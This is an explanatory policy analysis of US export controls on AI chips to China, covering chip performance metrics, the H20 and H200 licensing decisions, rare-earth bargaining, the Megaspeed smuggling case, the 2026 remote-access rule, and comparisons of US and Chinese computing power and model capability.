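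Washington can also use export controls to bargain, by restricting a chip and offering to lift the restriction in exchange for something such as a steady supply of minerals. This works only if Beijing wants the chip and believes that Washington would allow its sale.

Finally, an export control can enforce an agreed limit. Suppose the two governments promised to test their most powerful AI models for certain dangers before releasing them. Washington could allow chip sales to China only as long as China kept its promise. No such agreement exists yet.

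Those who put deterrence first mostly want denial and delay. Those among them who seek victory, such as Pottinger and Gallagher, have reason to want the longest possible delay, while those who want only a balance of power could settle for keeping the best chips from the Chinese military. Supporters of managed coexistence have more reason to bargain over restrictions and to enforce limits, but few would sell China everything, and they may also favour denying chips to the military.

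These purposes conflict. A control that may be traded away is weak as a means of denial, because the Chinese military can expect to get the chips after the next round of trade talks. A permanent ban denies chips more effectively but gives Beijing nothing to bargain for. It also cannot enforce an agreement, since a country that already gets no chips has none to lose by cheating. Delay and bargaining conflict over timing. As China makes more of its own chips, it will concede less to get American ones, so a negotiator wants to sell early, while someone protecting a lead wants to keep withholding them.

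### How the rules measure a chip

The rules rank chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP, which BIS adopted in its 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in AI. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number.

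Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 74 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations, or 494.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting performance at a different bit length. The H20 does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so its TPP is still 2,368.

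BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell several small chips that each score below the limit but together match the performance of a large one.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Position under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | Below the limits of 2,400 for TPP and, for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, 3.2 for density |
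| H200 | 15,824 | about 19.4 | More than three times the main limit of 4,800 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under both limits, but TPP doesn't account for memory. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes of data per second between its memory and its processors, which is faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. Running a finished model often requires fast memory more than fast arithmetic, so the H20 was good for that work even though it was poor for training.

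### From the first rules to the H20 ban

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which kept almost the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density, or processing power relative to chip area. The new rule covered both chips, so Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with it.

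The Biden administration added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. In its last week it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and restricted exports of the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced closed models. After allies and the industry protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

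In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by telling Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. By July the administration had promised to grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

China's leverage over rare earths was a large part of the reason for the reversal on the H20. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. A car needs only a small amount, for the magnets in its motors, but a car factory that runs out has to stop production, and a new refinery takes years to build. China's position in rare earths therefore resembles the US position in chips.

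When Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, factories abroad ran short of them within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago assembly plant for a week in May. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would speed up its approvals and that the United States would lift some recent restrictions, including those on chip-design software. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later linked the return of H20 sales to the deal over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control a negotiating chip. The administration had cited national security for the control in April, but by July it was using it for bargaining.

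The next exchange began on September 29, 2025, when BIS extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, bringing thousands more Chinese companies under American restrictions. On October 9, Beijing announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export many goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It borrowed this method from Washington, which had long claimed authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. President Trump threatened his 100 percent tariff the next day.

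The truce at Busan three weeks later suspended for a year both the American ownership rule and China's October measures. China kept the licensing system it had set up in April, and the United States kept its main chip controls. Rare earths gave Beijing enough leverage to stop Washington from adding restrictions, but not enough to make it remove the most important ones.

Someone who puts deterrence first could conclude that the United States should build its own refineries before it restricts anything else, while supporters of coexistence can point out that both governments backed down. The episode also showed a practical limit to denial, because if Washington has to withdraw a control whenever Beijing withholds magnets, the control protects American security only while the United States has enough magnets.

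### The opening to H200 sales

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a total processing performance of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

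The decision to license H200 sales is hard to explain as denial. The United States had stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 as a security risk, and nine months later it was offering licences for the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing performance. Bargaining explains more of the decision, since it followed trade talks, but the published terms of the truce did not include H200 sales or a Chinese concession in return for them.

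The conditions published in the Federal Register fit the aim of preserving a lead somewhat better. A company may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. It must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. These conditions protect American supply, but the cap rises whenever Americans buy more, so it does not limit China to a fixed amount of computing power.

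Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disclosed the scale of the programme on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026.

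The largest buyers, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, each received approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and, through subsidiaries, another 75,000 from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba received approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and Baidu for 43,000.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is awkward for a policy meant to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, notes that some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had granted their licences. Being on the list also does not prove that a company would give these chips to the military.

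### What China lets its companies buy

The tables Mast released, dated May 11, 2026, mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, Beijing was the main obstacle to shipments.

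China began admitting some H200s in August under its own case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of the chips Washington had licensed had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

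In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for running the trained models.

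The figure of 600,000 should be treated with some caution. Nvidia's licensed sales in China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips. Other sales may account for some of the difference, but Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before July unlikely. Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and forecasts no further licensed sales of them.

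As of early December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Type of chip | What Washington allows | What Beijing allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips | No sales to China | Buyers can find Blackwell servers only on the unofficial market |
| Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X | Sales with a licence, decided case by case | Limited numbers of H200s, mainly for training, and no bulk imports |
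| Weaker chips designed to comply with the controls | Sales of models that stay below the limits | Large companies have placed orders, but Beijing can still restrict deliveries |

The weaker chips may matter more than they seem to, because a limit on each chip does not limit how much computing power China can buy in total. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card had the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H20, an assumption made only for illustration, their combined TPP would equal that of about 450,000 H200s. Weaker cards are harder to combine for a large training run, but they can run finished models.

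### Smuggling, renting and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can smuggle it or rent it. A smuggler typically sets up a buyer in a third country, declares that the chips are going to a data centre there and sends them on to China. With renting, or remote access, the Chinese company sends its data to a foreign data centre, trains a model there and downloads the result.

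Until November 2026, American law treated smuggling chips and renting them differently. Smuggling was a crime. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre anywhere outside the United States, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary from June. But the company could often rent the same chips from a foreign owner.

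Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and US officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. American agents inspected a site in Singapore the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

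Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating. The case became a scandal in Washington in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia, and the investigations have not established how many chips, if any, reached China.

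High prices help explain why people smuggle chips into China. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million for a server with Blackwell chips. The high Blackwell price suggests that the American ban makes those chips scarce. The H200's price tripled while Washington was opening sales, so Beijing's import limits probably explain much of that increase.

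### The November rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its new restrictions on November 16, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The restrictions apply to customers headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

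A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides such customers with a significant amount of computing power. The data centre can be anywhere. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each. A company in Japan could therefore rent 700 to ByteDance without triggering the requirement but would need a licence for 800. Renting 400 from each of two data centres that it runs as a single system would also require a licence, because BIS adds them together.

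The limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips used in a large training run. It allows ordinary business use and small experiments, but a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model abroad would need licensed capacity or many unconnected suppliers.

Chip sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must also identify their customers, including anyone in the embargoed countries who indirectly owns or controls them. Otherwise a Chinese company could rent chips through a shell company in Dubai. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, are exempt if the operator meets reporting and checking requirements. That exemption may be hard to police, since an operator can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language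 model.

BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so most buyers there now need a licence for advanced chips whether or not they serve Chinese customers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report the sales. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. These measures put some of the burden of containing China on governments that Washington wants as partners.

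The restrictions took effect on November 19, the day the rule was published in the Federal Register, according to its text. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, says they took effect as soon as BIS issued them on November 16. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster gives January 19, 2027, as the deadline for public comments and mentions a separate 30-day allowance for some chips already in transit.

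BIS could act this quickly because it issued an "interim final rule", which lets an agency skip much of the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That speed creates legal risk. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about earlier data centre projects contestable, so companies may challenge them. President Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20, when he announced that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries". The rule contains no such ban, and he gave no details.

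### What Congress might add

The House has passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would still matter after the November rule, because a president can withdraw a regulation far more easily than a law. Newsday reports that senators have proposed several measures. One would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, another would have the Commerce Department track chips after their sale, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

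Congressional review would affect the purpose of the controls most. If Congress could block a sale, Beijing could rely less on getting chips through a deal with the president, which would make denial more credible and bargaining harder. Tracking the chips would serve all four purposes, since any limit works better if Washington knows where they are.

None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both houses by then.

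### Whether controls slow China or help it

Supporters of controls argue that China would have more and better AI today if it could buy chips freely. Critics answer that the controls push China to make its own chips, and that American companies lose a large market and the influence that goes with it. Both effects can happen at once, so the dispute is about how large each one is and how soon it occurs.

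There is fairly strong evidence that the controls are slowing China now. Chinese companies want American chips even when their government discourages buying them, and they pay several times the normal price on the unofficial market. AsiaOne reports that no Chinese chip yet matches the H200, which is two generations old by Nvidia's count. Senators who wrote to the Commerce Department on November 12 cited estimates that Chinese frontier AI is six to nine months behind. That gap may have other causes, including American advantages in money and talent, so it does not by itself show what the controls achieved.

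Critics can point to Nvidia's lost sales in China. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He had an interest in stressing the loss, but Nvidia's forecast for China now includes no licensed Hopper sales. Chinese chipmakers have taken much of the business that would once have gone to Nvidia, and they can spend the revenue on developing better chips.

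The sales of 2025 and 2026 partly tested the critics' argument. If American bans were the main reason for China's drive toward self-sufficiency, lifting them should have weakened that drive. But after Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators soon questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. When Washington allowed the H200, Beijing held back most imports. Continued sales therefore seem unlikely to keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing also recognizes that dependence and is avoiding it.

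Critics are probably partly right that Beijing learned from the bans of 2022 and 2023 not to rely on American chips. But China had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal years earlier, and its government had put large sums into the industry since 2014. The controls more likely sped up that policy than created it. Either way, Washington cannot undo the lesson by selling chips now.

Bans on finished chips and bans on chipmaking equipment also have opposite effects on China's self-sufficiency. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips order more from Huawei, whose manufacturers struggle to fill those orders without the best machines. Restricting chips but not machines would therefore give China both a reason to become self-sufficient and the means to do it. Selling chips while withholding machines makes more sense than critics of H200 sales usually acknowledge, but Beijing has made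 that policy less effective by rationing the chips.

By keeping H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing slows its own AI companies today so that its chipmakers will have customers. The decision also reduces what Washington can get for the H200 in a negotiation. Beijing will give up little for a chip it does not want its companies to rely on, and would probably give more for Blackwell chips or advanced machines. Washington also has the most reason to deny Beijing those products, so the controls with the greatest bargaining value are the ones it would be least willing to trade under a deterrence-first strategy.

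### A new control three days before a summit

BIS announced the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The record points more to domestic trouble than to deliberate pressure, though the timing could suggest that Washington wanted a new restriction to trade away in the talks.

The rule was already well under way. Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was nearly ready and might help the department answer its critics. Huang had just resigned, Bessent was accusing the department of acting too late against Megaspeed, and senators were asking for tighter controls. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) also connected the announcement to the resignation. The Bureau of Industry and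 Security took the unusual step of stating in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

Bessent, who has led much of the trade diplomacy with Beijing, gave his speech on de-risking six days before the announcement. He was therefore maintaining the truce while pressing for a tighter control. In that sense the administration did combine pressure with stability, though a scandal seems to have determined the timing.

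Stability had earlier taken priority. On November 16, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the argument. If he did, officials put off enforcing a rule because they feared China's reaction, while the company they suspected could still do business with other suppliers. That is the drawback of treating export controls as part of the relationship with Beijing.

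China called the new restrictions "economic coercion", but Xi still met Trump. In 2025 Beijing had responded to a new American control within ten days by tightening its controls on rare earths. Its milder response this time is some evidence that the truce can survive a new restriction. Beijing may also not have minded much, because Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia have more reason to buy Chinese ones.

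The licences due by February 17, 2027, will be harder to ignore. BIS will decide them case by case, so it can refuse Chinese customers the capacity they now rent or let most of the existing contracts continue. Refusals would make the rule a real attempt at denial or delay and give Beijing a specific loss to retaliate for. If BIS approves the contracts during trade talks, Chinese negotiators will have good reason to think that the United States would trade this control for concessions too.

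## The American lead in computing power and what it buys

Washington uses export controls partly to stay ahead in AI, but a country can be ahead in several ways. It can have better chips and more of them, more computing power, more capable models, or companies and armed forces that use AI more. The size of the American lead varies greatly across these measures. Nvidia's chips are about four years ahead of Huawei's, and the United States has about seven times China's computing power, but the best American models are only about four to eight months ahead.

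### Chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does about seven times as much as the Ascend.

Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. To compare their total computing power, Epoch converts all chips into "H100-equivalents", so that a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. By that measure, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

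Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it fits about half as many transistors onto each square millimetre as TSMC does. At present, though, a bigger constraint on Huawei is its shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

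Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Its chips are also better value for running finished models than for training new ones, because memory speed matters more when running them. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's and Nvidia's chips may offer about the same memory speed per dollar, although it had to guess Huawei's price. But Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 the company put off selling its AI chips abroad.

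### Total computing power and electricity

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is larger than Huawei's output alone could supply because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

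Other estimates of China's share differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at about 11 percent, but it measures the electricity the chips use, which overstates the computing power of a country with less efficient chips. The forecast assumes China's share will reach about 15 percent by 2031.

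The gap is wider between the largest individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's past sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

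If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million in total. Colossus 2 has more than 1.1 million, over half as many as China had then.

China's advantage is in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cheap, plentiful power also lets Chinese companies tolerate inefficient chips. The chips now running at Horinger have about 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses has about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, by Epoch AI's figures.

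China's advantage in electricity cannot make up for the chips its companies are unable to get. That advantage would matter much more if Chinese factories could mass-produce better chips, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030. By then, American companies could be short of the power to run more chips.

### Turning a gap in capacity into months

A ratio such as 14 to 1 is easier to compare with a gap between models if it is converted into time:

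**Months of lead = log₂(capacity ratio) × doubling time in months**

The logarithm gives the number of times the follower must double its capacity to match the leader's today. If Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, then Colossus 2 has 14.3 times as much as Horinger, a gap of 3.84 doublings. If Horinger's capacity doubles every eight months, the lead is about 31 months.

The eight-month doubling time is illustrative, but it is close to measured ones. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the lead would be 27 months. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, which would make the lead 35 months.

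| Comparison | Ratio | Doublings | Lead at eight months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, central estimate | 14.3 | 3.84 | 31 months |
| The same, if Horinger has 141,000 H100-equivalents | 8.2 | 3.04 | 24 months |
| The same, if Horinger has 36,000 | 32 | 5.00 | 40 months |
| American and Chinese shares of computing power since 2022 | 7.2 | 2.85 | 23 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 | 4.71 | 38 months |

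The formula assumes that the follower grows as fast as the leader has, but Horinger probably will not. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would mean doubling about every 19 months. At that pace, it would take about six years to match the present size of Colossus 2. China could build larger sites elsewhere if it had the chips to fill them.

### Models

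The American lead in AI models is much smaller than the lead in computing power. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's index of results on many tests. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

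News reports more often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from the Chinese state newspaper, put it at about 3 percent in October. These figures do not form a single trend. A small percentage can also hide a large difference in ability, because a test on which most good models score near the maximum cannot show how much better the best one is.

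Rankings depend heavily on the date. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026. By September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Park (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reported that its successor was fourth in October, three points behind the best American model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, suggests fitting a smooth line to each country's results and measuring the distance between the lines, so that the estimated gap depends less on the latest release.

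The size of the gap also varies by task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its first-rate results in designing web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in hacking. The two government institutes tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and it never ran its own code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

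These results are preliminary and cover only one Chinese model and one kind of work. Park reported that by October a DeepSeek model ranked second overall in a different cybersecurity evaluation. Still, hard tests of this kind deserve more weight than general rankings in assessing the military balance.

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

A country can have excellent models and gain little from them if few people use them for anything important. Revenue is a rough measure of use. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. This comparison probably understates Chinese use, because Chinese models are often cheaper and anyone can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer. China also leads in industrial robots, so its factories may find uses for AI faster than chatbot sales suggest.

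Military use is even harder to compare, because neither government publishes figures showing how much its forces depend on AI. Computing power is a poor guide, since many military uses need few chips. An army also needs good data, equipment that can receive the AI's results and officers who trust them, and the country with fewer chips could easily be ahead in some of these.

### Why Chinese models trail by less

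The United States has a 31-month lead in the biggest data centre but only a seven-month lead in models. Part of the difference comes from comparing single sites, since the same calculation for whole countries gives a lead of 23 months. Even that figure is not a forecast for models, because no developer uses all of its country's chips. A Chinese company needs only enough computing power for its own training runs, while much of the American total is used to answer customers' questions.

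Better methods explain more of the difference. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the American open model OLMo 3.1 Think achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers chose their training data more carefully. Followers benefit from these advances because they can read what others have published and skip their failed experiments. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, while American ones use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance.

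Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Estimates of the chips in China leave these out, as Epoch AI notes of its own smuggling figures. In October, ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that rentals would give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year. Washington restricted remote access a few weeks after the forecast came out, so the 2027 figure now depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

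Finally, the published seven-month gap is between released models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they use only internally. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after developing them, the real gap is larger.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner may have spent months of computing time finding out, by trial and error, how to make it solve hard problems. The answers contain much of what the owner achieved, so the developer can get much of the benefit without repeating the work. Distillation is legal in itself, and companies often use it to make small versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

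On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a Reuters report from November. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether distillation is wrong than about whether it happens.

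They also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may account for K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But K3 might also have done badly because Moonshot had less computing power for that kind of training, or wasn't very interested in it.

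A better test would come if American companies became good at blocking distillation. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to American ones, the gap should then widen within a generation or two of models. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind, their own research and their access to chips explain more than distillation does. The dispute matters for export controls because distillation lets Chinese developers get more out of each chip. Washington could tighten the controls and see little effect on Chinese models as long as their developers could keep learning from American ones.

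### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether China can do without American chips. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the technology site TechNode. This is good evidence that a leading Chinese company can run a model for the public on Chinese hardware, but weaker evidence that it can train one, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest.

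Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Some companies have reportedly trained models without Western chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

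DeepSeek wants to go much further and build a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At Horinger, each Ascend chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 660,000 chips, twice as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. So DeepSeek will probably have to build the cluster over several years, and other Chinese companies will compete for the same chips.

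### What each position concludes

People who put deterrence first generally want to widen the lead. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A sale of that size is plausible, since companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips there. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so such a sale would also have more than doubled the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

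They can accept that Chinese models are close behind and still think that computing power matters. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about seven copies for each one in China. It could use the extra copies to write software, test drugs or look for flaws in its own networks. Lennart Heim of RAND argues that an advantage in computing power "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025).

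Some go further because, like Amodei, they expect AI to speed up its own development. AI research consists largely of running experiments on chips, so a country with seven times the chips could do far more research at once. A seven-month lead in models might then grow without further help from export controls.

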